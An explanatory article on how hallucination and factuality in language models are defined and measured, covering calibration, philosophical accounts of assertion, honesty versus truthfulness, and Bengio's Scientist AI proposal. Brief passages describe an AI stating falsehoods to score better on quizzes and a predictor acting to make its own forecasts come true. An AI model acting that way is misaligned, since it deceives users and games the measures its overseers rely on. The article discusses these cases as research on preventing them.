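# Mathematical definitions of factuality and hallucination in language models

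## Language models, claims and the shifting meaning of hallucination

In AI research, a hallucination is, roughly, fluent text from a language model that is false or that has no support in the material the model was working from. These are different things, so a published hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which one was counted.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a closed-end investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, though the initials don't match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three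 answers were wrong, and none of the responses was "I don't know" or a request for more context.

### Texts and their probabilities

To define an error rate for such a system, one first needs a mathematical picture of the system. The usual picture is simple: a language model is a probability distribution over texts. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

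p̂(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Here p̂ is the model's distribution, and p is the distribution that the training text comes from. Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits p̂ to a large sample from p.

Suppose a model is given the opening "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", which Kalai and colleagues use. If it gives the next token "March" a probability of 0.1 and, after "March", gives "3" a probability of 0.04 (the numbers are invented), the continuation "March 3" has probability 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. This calculation does not use Kalai's actual birthday. The probability of a text measures how likely it is to appear, and a popular mistake can easily appear more often than an obscure truth. One claim can also be worded in many ways, each with its own probability.

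In a chatbot, the opening is the prompt, c, and the continuation is the response, r, so the relevant probability is p̂(r | c). The software usually generates a response by sampling. It draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce a true response one time and a false one the next. For this reason, the formal definitions use a hallucination rate, which is the probability that a sampled output is a hallucination under the chosen definition. Always picking the most likely token would remove the randomness, but that token can still be wrong.

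Some responses are abstentions, which decline to answer, such as "I don't know". Mathematically they are texts like any others, but they make any error rate harder to interpret. *Why language models hallucinate*, an earlier version of the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, points out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. A hallucination rate of zero is therefore easy to reach and proves very little on its own. OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer, but does not specify by how much.

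### Calibration

Many of the later definitions rely on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, following the statistician Philip Dawid. The forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 40 days and a 10% chance on another 60. If it rains on 32 of the 40 days and 6 of the 60, the forecaster is calibrated, because the forecasts match the frequencies exactly.

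Calibration has weaker and stricter versions. The weakest requires only that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. Suppose instead that it had rained on 20 of the "80%" days and 18 of the "10%" days. The total is still 38 and the average forecast is still 38%, so the forecaster passes, even though half of the "80%" days were dry. A stricter test considers only days when the forecast exceeded some threshold, say 50%, and the forecaster fails it. Dawid's requirement, which is stricter still, is that for every value t, it must rain on about a fraction t of the days with forecast t.

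A forecaster can pass even Dawid's test with little knowledge. If it rains on 38% of days, a forecaster who says "38%" every day passes, but the forecasts give no indication of which days will be wet.

Calibration and truthfulness are separate properties in a model that generates text. Suppose the training data hold no information about somebody's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. That forecast is well calibrated. But when the model generates an answer, it samples one date and states it confidently, without indicating that its probability was only 1/365. The statement will be false 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues build a theorem on this tension between calibration and truthfulness.

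### Translations that lost their source

In psychology, "hallucination" means a perception without an outside stimulus. Computer vision researchers borrowed the word before it was applied to language models, and at first they used it in a positive sense, as Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) recount in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. A program "hallucinated" the detail people wanted when it sharpened a blurred photograph or filled in a missing patch.

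In machine translation, "hallucination" became a name for a kind of error. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used it in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* for translations "completely untethered from the source material". They tested for it by changing the input slightly and checking whether the output changed drastically. Later work cites the paper under the name of its co-author Katherine Lee.

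Raunak and colleagues (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, ran a simplified version. They translated a German sentence into English, inserted one common token at the front of the German, translated it again, and recorded a hallucination if the two translations had little in common. They did this with 30 different tokens for two sets of 100 training sentences, those the model had memorised most strongly and a random selection from the rest. A sentence counts as memorised if the model translates it much worse when trained without it. At least one hallucination occurred for 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the random sentences. The difference depends on the measure of memorisation, and shrank to 8 against 4 with exact match, the crudest measure.

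This definition is attractive because a computer can apply it without knowing whether anything is true. But it misses many errors. For example, a system that always translates "Thursday" as "Tuesday", no matter what one inserts in front, passes the test.

Raunak and colleagues therefore added a category of natural hallucinations, which are severely inadequate translations of unaltered source sentences. One of their models turned a German sentence about the need for rigorous inspections into "blood alone moves the wheel of history", and a sentence about pizza production into a repetitive loop about the United States. They needed human readers to identify these hallucinations, because the problem did not show up in ordinary quality scores. In one experiment they added 21 German sentences to the training data, each repeated a thousand times with a different unrelated translation. The resulting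 model scored 34.03 on the standard test, slightly above the 33.65 of a model trained on clean data, but 76% of its translations of those 21 sentences were repetitive loops.

### Summaries, and two meanings of "intrinsic"

A hallucinated translation can be wrong as a whole, but summaries tend to contain smaller errors, so the definition of hallucination was narrowed to apply to individual spans of text. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words, even a single word, that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document count as supported.

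Under this rule, a true statement can still be a hallucination. For example, one of their BBC articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but doesn't give the year of the election. A summary that mentions the "2016 London mayoral election" therefore contains a hallucination, although the election did take place in 2016. The BBC's own summary also included the year.

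Maynez and colleagues had three annotators read single-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. In the output of BERTS2S, the best of four systems, 73.1% of summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as hallucinated. For the summaries the BBC's journalists had written, the figure was 76.9%. These figures measure departure from the document, so they don't show that the journalists made things up more often than BERTS2S did. The journalists were writing introductions and added background they knew.

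In a second round, the annotators checked the unfaithful machine summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search. Only 7.8% of all BERTS2S summaries were unfaithful but judged true by all three annotators. So when these models departed from the document, they nearly always got something wrong. The journalists' departures were presumably accurate, though Maynez and colleagues assumed this without checking.

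The same paper introduced a distinction that nearly every later survey repeats. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one brings in material from elsewhere, such as "2016". Ji and colleagues kept the two terms in their survey but changed their definitions, so that an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that says 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the source discusses COVID-19 vaccine trials without mentioning China, a summary saying that China has begun trials contains an extrinsic one.

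The two versions usually agree, but they differ on the London summary that refers to "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". For Maynez and colleagues this error is intrinsic, because it garbles a name and an office that both occur in the article. Under the wording of Ji and colleagues it looks extrinsic, because the article never denies that Khan once held the post. Anyone who compares rates of "intrinsic hallucination" across papers therefore has to check which version the annotators used.

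### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement with a supplied source, while factuality is agreement with facts about the world. The BBC summary with "2016" in it is factual on that point but unfaithful. A summary that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful but not factual. Ji and colleagues note that some researchers treat the source itself as the standard of fact, in which case the two terms mean the same thing.

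Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a prompt that contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and a question about where Holmes lives. The response is that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Under the definitions used in their own fields, a summarisation researcher might rightly call this a hallucination, because it contradicts the supplied text, while someone who works on general question answering might rightly call it correct.

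With the rise of chatbots, "hallucination" came to mean a plausible false statement about the world, because someone who types a bare question supplies no document for the answer to be faithful to. The PGGB answers are hallucinations in this sense. The older sense survived, and *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) describes a scheme that counts both as hallucinations. In this scheme, the claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon is a factuality hallucination. If a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model responds "The capital of France is Paris", that is a faithfulness hallucination, even though the sentence is true. Liu and colleagues report that researchers have more recently extended the word to actions, when a model working as an agent does something that conflicts with its instructions or surroundings.

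The term remains in dispute. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collected definitions from fourteen bibliographic databases, including MEDLINE and Google Scholar. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), that survey found no consistent usage. *SHS* also objects to the word on philosophical grounds, arguing that a model does not misperceive anything because it is indifferent to truth. Kalai and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each supply a formal definition, so Brunello's complaint that the field still lacks a quantitative one seems a little too strong. However, the field has not agreed on which definition to use.

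### Four choices

Turning these usages into a formula requires settling four questions, all raised by the PGGB answers: which outputs assert something, how to divide them into claims, what to check the claims against, and how to count the errors.

DeepSeek's response began with "Of course!", which is not a claim. A definition needs some way to exclude such text, along with questions, fiction and quotations. Claude's response contained an expansion of the letters, a description of the thing as a closed-end fund, and a statement that the fund trades in New York. These could count as one false claim or three. The standard of comparison might be a document, a database, the training data or the world, and Liu and colleagues make this choice explicit in their definition by requiring a "reference world model".

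Two ways of counting errors can rank the same models differently. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares several models by the share of individual claims that are incorrect and by the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. The model o3 does very slightly better than GPT-4o on the first measure (12.7% against 12.9%) but worse on the second (22.0% against 20.6%). Part of the reason may be that o3's responses contained more claims, and so more chances for error (they averaged 7.7 correct claims each, against 6.8 for GPT-4o). Another part may be that the second measure leaves out minor errors.

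The denominator can matter far more than that. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current benchmark of factual questions, defines its hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the benchmark's description implies, the model gets about 12% of the questions wrong. Dividing that by the 21% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of around 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions it cannot answer.

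## When an output counts as a factual assertion

A false sentence is an error only when somebody or something puts it forward as true. A novelist who writes that Paris is in Italy has not made a mistake about geography. Philosophers have long argued over what counts as putting a claim forward as true.

### Content and force

The logician Gottlob Frege separated the content of a sentence from the force with which someone utters it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker can state that a beer is in the fridge, ask whether it is, wish that it were, or order someone to put it there. The content is the same each time, but only the statement has what Frege called assertoric force. John Searle later wrote this structure as F(p), where F is the force and p is the content. He also said that assertions have a "word-to-world" direction of fit, meaning that the words are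 supposed to match the world, whereas with an order the world is supposed to change to match the words.

Grammar is a poor guide to whether a sentence is being used as an assertion. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone reciting "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day" for its sound. The sentence is declarative, but the speaker isn't informing anybody about a curfew. A program that counted every declarative sentence as an assertion would be easy to write, but it would mistake many of the sentences in a short story for false assertions.

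The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) lists six main accounts of what makes an utterance an assertion. Discussions of language models mostly draw on accounts based on belief, on a norm of knowledge and on commitment.

### Expressing a belief

On the belief account, to assert p is to express the belief that p. The best evidence for this account is a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" has the form p ∧ ¬B(p), where B(p) means that the speaker believes p. It could be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. According to Moore, people who assert something imply that they believe or know it, so asserting the first half of the sentence conflicts with the second half.

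The account can't require speakers to believe what they say, because liars make assertions too. Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that it requires at most the capacity to believe or disbelieve what one says. It is unclear whether language models have that capacity. They cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of internal activity in two models that tracked whether an input statement was true. When the experimenters shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. That looks somewhat like belief, though other researchers urge caution about the interpretation.

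*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise what assertion requires of a speaker. It asked 12 models whether statements by a character called Robin made sense, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Overall, the models accepted these less often than coherent sentences and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. In another version, Robin reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and adds the second half as her own comment. This raised acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of coherent sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively, which indicates that most of the models can tell asserting from reading aloud.

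But they don't seem to work this out by thinking about Robin. Suppose she has good engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but believes that it isn't. Let A(s, p) be 1 if a speaker in state s may assert p, and 0 if not. Two candidate norms are:

- Belief norm: A(s, p) = 1 only if the speaker in s believes p.
- Justification norm: A(s, p) = 1 only if the evidence the speaker has in s justifies p.

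The justification norm allows Robin to say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is," while under the belief norm she should say that it is unsafe. When asked what Robin would say, most of the models followed the belief norm. But when asked what state Robin might be in if she said the paradoxical sentence, many of the same models included the state in which they had answered that she wouldn't say it. With reasoning switched on, such mismatches occurred in 27% to 58% of the possible cases, depending on the model family. Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of the reasoning traces from the Qwen models and Claude Haiku. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about the paradox and apply it. Applying a recalled rule may be good enough for a program that labels other people's sentences, but it doesn't show that a model's own answers express beliefs.

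### Answering to a norm

Timothy Williamson defines assertion by a knowledge rule. As *Norms of Assertion* words it, one shouldn't say what one doesn't know to be true. Williamson compared assertion to chess, because this rule makes an utterance an assertion in the same way that the rules of chess make moving a piece of wood a chess move. On this definition, a speaker S asserts p if and only if, in saying p, S is obliged to know p.

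An assertion is only "subject to" the rule under this definition, so someone who breaks the rule has still made an assertion, though an improper one. This fits hallucinations well. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that has no access to a calendar and outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM". The paper treats the output as an assertion that claims knowledge, made without justification.

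It is hard to explain why the knowledge rule applies to a given speaker. The rules of chess apply because the players have adopted them, but nobody adopted the knowledge rule. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is the right rule, since rival norms require only truth, belief or justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* adds that people seem to recognise an utterance as an assertion before they judge it by any norm. The account is therefore seriously defective for anyone labelling model outputs, because it can't help them identify which outputs are assertions. Herman Cappelen goes further and denies that "assertion" picks out any single kind of act.

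### Undertaking a commitment

For Robert Brandom, to assert p is to take on a commitment. The speaker must give reasons for p if challenged and accept what follows from it, while listeners may use p as a premise in their own reasoning. The speaker's entitlement is whatever backs up the commitment. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies this to text whose statements are stronger than the entitlement behind them, which does harm through what readers infer from it. For example, someone who read Claude's answer about PGGB could reasonably have tried to look up the fund's share price.

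A tester can check a model's commitments from the outside by asking it further questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a speaker who asserts a proposition as committed to others that the speaker can't deny without incoherence. If a model answers "Paris is in Italy", it is committed to "Paris is in Europe" and can't coherently go on to say that Paris is in France. However, a contradiction counts against the model only if both statements were meant as factual claims. If one of them was sarcastic, there is no incoherence, so the tester must first know how each statement was meant.

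By this standard, people expect an asserter to defend a claim, explain it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. Williams and Bayne judge that advanced chatbots do all of this to an impressive degree. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that Brandom also requires participants to keep score of one another's commitments and hold one another to account. On this stricter view, a model only produces candidate moves, and people decide whether those moves are acceptable.

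### Do language models assert anything?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) give what is probably the most careful argument that language models don't make assertions. In *AI assertion*, they argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and that the parties it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement, because its outputs function only as likely continuations of a text. Further training for correctness may allow a model to meet it.

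It is harder to show that chatbots can be sanctioned. As Williams and Bayne present the argument, a speaker is open to sanction only if listeners track its credibility, it is sensitive to that tracking, and losing credibility is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Users track its credibility and it responds, but it seems absurd to say that they have punished it or that it asserts anything, because nothing is bad for a thermometer. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so they draw the same conclusion about chatbots.

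On the other side, Williams and Bayne point out that chatbots do many things with text, including asking questions, issuing warnings, quoting and playing games of pretence. People who worry about hallucination already assume that only some outputs present things as facts, since they don't mind a false sentence in a story they asked for. Williams and Bayne answer the objections that chatbots lack understanding, attitudes or a grasp of other minds by arguing that all of these come in degrees. A toddler who says "zoo!" when asked about her day is on the way to asserting that she went to the zoo. They class chatbots, like toddlers, as "proto-asserters".

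Other philosophers deny that a model's outputs have any literal meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, hold that the model lacks the intentions that meaning requires. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that the outputs have meaning only within a game of make-believe, in which users treat the chatbot as a character who can talk. Taken strictly, both views imply that no output can be literally false. But Mallory accepts that people can learn about the world from chatbots, much as they learn from scientific instruments, and an instrument can give a wrong reading.

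A popular compromise is that the machine speaks on someone else's behalf, an idea that goes back to *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013). In Nickel's example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour and is responsible for what she says there. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel apply a similar idea to an AI system that issues traffic fines for a police department, where the department implicitly endorses the system's outputs.

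This works for the police, but I doubt that it can be stretched to cover a general-purpose chatbot.

OpenAI never endorsed "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and it warned users that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts". Butlin and Viebahn raise a further difficulty, as do Williams and Bayne. A proxy who only reads out a script asserts nothing, but a chatbot does more than read out a script. A proxy who is free to interpret makes assertions about what the principal thinks, so a chatbot in that role would need the same capacities that are in dispute. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* concludes that proxies can't solve the problem, so either chatbots don't speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

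The law could assign responsibility for a model's outputs even if it remains unsettled whether they count as assertions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose a truth duty for the companies that provide the models. They draw on a German case in which a court held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

Measuring hallucination doesn't require settling most of this dispute, because the objections are about the speaker's beliefs, interests and responsibility, and a hallucination rate describes only the text. The person who asked about PGGB got false information whether or not anyone asserted it. A workable definition therefore counts an output, or part of one, as a factual assertion if a reasonable reader who knows the context would take it to present a claim as true. This definition keeps the commitment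 account's idea that listeners may rely on what they are told, but it doesn't require the model to be a member of the community.

It is hard to tell whether a pretrained model's output is a factual assertion. A continuation of "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" could belong to a biography or a novel, and there may be no user question to settle which. A definition for such models therefore has to stipulate that the texts are factual.

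### Truthfulness and honesty

A speaker can fail by saying something false or by saying something they don't believe. The 2021 report *Truthful AI*, by Owain Evans and colleagues, gives each standard a formula, which Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, quote:

- Truthfulness: "If AI states φ, then φ is true".
- Honesty: "If AI states φ, then AI believes φ".

Honesty and truthfulness do not imply each other. In a later call for research, Evans describes a system that believes the Earth is flat. The system is honest but not truthful if it says so, and truthful but not honest if it says the Earth is round in order to do better on science quizzes.

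Definitions of factual hallucination almost always test for truthfulness. The practical reason is that one can check a statement against the world without looking inside the model, while it's unclear what would count as a model's belief. Evans gives the example of a model that accurately predicts that a scientist would answer "Yes" to some question and a layperson would answer "No", which leaves open whether the model knows that the answer is "Yes".

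Evans and colleagues also preferred truthfulness for reasons of principle. A rule that a system say only what it believes gives the system an incentive to start believing falsehoods it would benefit from stating. The rule also permits negligent falsehoods, which the system should have recognised as probably false.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that these problems come from too thin a definition of honesty. They define an act as honest insofar as it gives the other person objective reasons to trust the speaker to cooperate. Talking oneself into a convenient belief fails that test, and so does carelessness. They also show that a true statement can mislead. In their example, Mary had a date with her ex-boyfriend Valentino last night. When John asks whether she has seen Valentino this week, she replies, "Valentino's been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks." Her reply is true,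 but it suggests that she hasn't seen him.

Mary's reply would score perfectly on any hallucination benchmark. It fails under the richer notion of honesty, but applying that notion requires considering the purpose of the conversation, the listener's stakes and the speaker's reasons, all of which are hard to express in a formula. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add that honesty in their sense applies only to systems that are appropriate to treat as persons. Hallucination rates have the advantage of also applying to tools.

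### One proposition in six settings

Let p be "Paris is in Italy". The table shows whether each account counts p itself as asserted, assuming the speaker can assert anything.

| Setting | Output | Belief | Knowledge norm | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to "Where is Paris?" | "Paris is in Italy." | Yes | Yes, in breach of the norm | Yes |
| Novel | "Paris is in Italy now, and the trains run late." | No | No | No |
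| Quotation | "The brochure reads 'Paris is in Italy'." | No | No | No |
| Conditional | "If Paris is in Italy, so is the Louvre." | No | No | No |
| Hedge | "Paris is probably in Italy." | Only if thinking p likely is enough for believing it | No: the speaker need not know p | No: the speaker need only defend p as likely |
| Role-play as a lost tourist | "Paris is in Italy." | No | No | No, unless the user may rely on it |

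The quotation does assert that the brochure contains those words, and that claim can itself be false. An automated judge that doesn't distinguish quoting a claim from asserting it will count a model's report of somebody else's mistake as the model's own. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored a system of cooperating models in which this had happened. A small change of wording can also turn a report into an endorsement. For example, "as the brochure correctly notes, Paris is in Italy" asserts p.

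The conditional asserts a link between two propositions, and it is reasonable because the Louvre is in Paris. It also shows why content and force have to be separate. One may infer q from "If p, then q" and "p" only if p means the same thing in both premises, although the speaker asserts p only in the second.

Role-play is harder to classify because users request it for different purposes. A user who asks for a comic scene with a lost tourist doesn't rely on the tourist's geography. But if the user writes "Act as my geography tutor" and asks where Paris is, the reply is an assertion under every account of assertion. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss a human parallel, a creationist teacher who teaches evolution without believing it. Her pupils may rely on what she says because she speaks as their teacher.

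Sometimes a user's request requires the model to output a false sentence. If a user asks a model to correct the grammar of "Paris are in Italy", and it outputs "Paris is in Italy", no account counts this as asserting that Paris is in Italy. Evans nevertheless lists such "obedient" falsehoods among the kinds of untruthfulness that a benchmark might explore. They may be worth measuring, but including them in a hallucination rate would penalise a model for correct editing.

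The set of claims in an output y has to depend on the prompt x as well, so it should be written C(x, y) rather than C(y), as Liu and colleagues write it. The string "Paris is in Italy" is the whole output in the answer, the role-play and the grammar exercise, and only the prompt distinguishes them. Their framework also allows a claim in fiction to be kept and checked against the world of the story. The novel's first line is then true, and a later chapter that puts Paris in France without explanation is false.

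### "Probably" and "70%"

There are two ways to understand a hedge. It might be a weaker act with the same content, a conjecture that p. John Turri, for example, ranks conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing by the credibility that each demands. Or it might be a full assertion with a weaker content, namely that p is probable. Liu and colleagues choose the latter and warn against collapsing "X is true" and "X is likely true" into one claim. The reason is that they have different truth conditions. Writing Pr(X | E) for the probability of X given a body of evidence E:

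- "X is true" is true if and only if X.
- "X is probably true" is true if and only if Pr(X | E) > 0.5.
- "X has probability 70%" is true if and only if Pr(X | E) = 0.7.

A bag holds ten balls, seven of them red. Someone draws a ball at random and hides it, and it happens to be blue. "The ball is red" is false, but "The ball is probably red" and "There is a 70% probability that the ball is red" are both true on the evidence available. If the bag had held eight red balls, the "probably" statement would still have been true, but the "70%" statement would have been false.

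Liu and colleagues exclude a bare "likely" from their framework but include "X is 70% likely to be true", because they consider it falsifiable. This is right for the bag example, where one can count the balls, but less clear for ordinary facts. If a model gives a 70% probability that a politician was born in March, and the birthday turns out to be in June, that doesn't refute the 70% figure, and there is no agreed body of evidence from which to calculate the correct probability.

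What one can do is score many such statements together. One check is calibration, applied to the claims labelled "70%" as it was to the forecaster's "80%" days. Another is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If the stated probability is q, and y is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, the penalty is

(q − y)²

A claim stated with 70% probability receives a penalty of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it is true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is false. If claims of this type are true with frequency r and the model states each with probability q, the average penalty is r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − r), so the model minimizes the average penalty by stating the actual frequency, q = r.

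If a model makes 100 claims, of which 70 are true, and labels each one "70%", its average squared error is 0.21. The error would be 0.30 if it stated every claim as certain, and 0.25 if it labeled each one "50%". An evaluator who strips out the hedges before checking would record 30 hallucinations in all three cases, and so would give the model no credit for expressing uncertainty.

Ignoring hedged claims altogether is no better, because a model could then reach a hallucination rate of zero by adding "probably" to every sentence. Numerical confidence levels prevent this, since each false claim stated with 70% confidence receives a penalty of 0.49 (0.7²). The word "probably" is harder to score. An evaluator who reads it as "more than 50%" can check only that most of the claims are true, so a model that is wrong on 49 out of 100 such claims would pass.

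## Separating facts from reported speech

Readers can usually tell from context whether a sentence asserts something, but pretraining mostly does not make this distinction. It trains the model to continue strings of tokens, whether they come from an encyclopedia entry, an advertisement or a liar's speech in a novel. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting the dataset before training so that the form of each sentence shows whether it records a fact or only records that somebody said something.

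Yoshua Bengio founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build the Scientist AI, which would be trained on the rewritten data. The system's central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and outputs the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. An ordinary language model would instead give the probability of those words appearing in a text.

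### Statements and their variables

The construction starts from a set S of valid statements. These are strings of natural language, mathematics or code that describe a definite property of the world. Each statement s has a variable v_s, which equals 1 if s is true and 0 if it is false. The set of all these variables is

V = {v_s : s ∈ S}

"Hello!" is not a valid statement, and neither is "Red is the best color", which looks like a claim but expresses a preference. Adding context turns them into statements that are true or false, such as "Yoshua uttered Hello!" and "Yoshua prefers the color red over others".

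Users can combine statements with "not" and "and", which are enough to build "or". The set S also includes statements about the individual binary digits of the Predictor's own published outputs. A complete model of the world needs variables for these outputs because publishing a prediction can change what happens next. For example, a price forecast can move the market.

### Two kinds of record

The training dataset Dₙ is a list of n statements observed to be true. Most text on the internet is not reliably true, so this seems impossible until one sees the trick. If it is doubtful whether X is true, it may still be certain that a particular website contained X on a particular date, and the dataset can record that instead. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, called the process a "truthification pipeline". The current name is epistemic contextualization.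 A dataset is contextualized when its syntax marks every record as exactly one of the following:

- A factual observation records a directly measured value, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement.
- A communication act records that a named agent uttered something, along with the source, venue and time. The record may also identify the utterance as a claim about the world.

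When in doubt, the process should default to the communication act. Bengio and colleagues cite the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The record is true because the society did state this.

This also lets the dataset include sentences whose status philosophers dispute. Some philosophers hold that "torture is wrong" is neither true nor false, but they all agree that "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is either true or false. But the accuracy argument covers only claims with a definite truth value, and Bengio and colleagues do not promise convergence on moral truth.

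### One newspaper claim in both forms

Suppose the *Harbour Gazette*, an invented newspaper, prints this sentence on 3 May 2024: "No traffic crossed the Mill Bridge yesterday." The system would represent the sentence in two ways.

| | Communication act, c | Factual syntax, f |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "The *Harbour Gazette* stated on 3 May 2024: No traffic crossed the Mill Bridge yesterday." | "No traffic crossed the Mill Bridge on 2 May 2024." |
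| Status | Observed, so its variable equals 1 | Not observed, so the system must estimate its probability |
| What a user can ask | Would the *Gazette*, or another source, say this? | Did this happen? |

Someone who queries the system in the communication-act form gets a prediction of what people would write, which is roughly what a language model provides. The factual form is for queries about the bridge itself. It is used both for verified records and for hypotheses such as f, which Bengio and colleagues call latent variables because nobody has observed their values.

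To get from c to f, the system needs a prior, P₀, which is a probability distribution that doesn't yet take account of the data. It covers a vast range of causal models, which are programs specifying how each variable depends on others, and it might favour shorter programs. Conditioning the prior on the dataset gives the posterior:

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

A query has a context x and a statement y. The ideal answer is Pₙ(y | x), the posterior probability that y is true given that x is true. The Predictor's answer is Q(y | x), and training should bring it as close as possible to the ideal answer.

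For the bridge, suppose the prior gives f a probability of 0.1. Suppose also that the *Gazette* would print the story with probability 0.9 if f were true and 0.01 if it were false. (All of these numbers are invented.) If the story is the only relevant record, Bayes' rule gives

Pₙ(f) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.91

Now suppose a user adds that an automatic counter on the bridge registered vehicles that day. If the counter registers vehicles on 99% of days with traffic and 1% of days without, the probability of f falls to about 0.09. The communication act c keeps its probability of 1, because the *Gazette* still printed the story. If the newspaper never issues corrections, the probability that it will repeat the story may hardly change either.

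Repetition alone need not raise the probability of f. Ten websites that copy the *Gazette* without checking would have done so whether or not the story was true, so their copies do not change the posterior. Bengio made the same point in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that even if many people say the Earth is flat, the best explanation that fits the rest of the data may be that they belong to a group with a false belief.

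Direct measurements and proofs are scarce outside science and mathematics, so the Predictor might get very little practice with the factual form. For this reason the design includes an Explainer, a second trained component that proposes statements which could help explain a given record. When a communication act asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. The predicted probability of the *Gazette* story then depends partly on the probability of f:

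0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.099

Training on the story therefore also adjusts the probability of f, although no record in the dataset settles whether f is true.

### The posterior as a standard of honesty

Bengio and colleagues define honesty by an external standard, which avoids the question of what a model believes. A Predictor is honest to the extent that it approximates Pₙ, and they use "honest" to mean "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". The ideal answer depends only on the prior, the class of models and the data, not on the effects of giving it.

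Accuracy alone would not guarantee this. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict his team's World Cup results and can do so by predicting a loss and then throwing the game. The proposal therefore forbids any training signal that depends on what happens after the system publishes a prediction. The paper's main safety theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of training a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase such a share.

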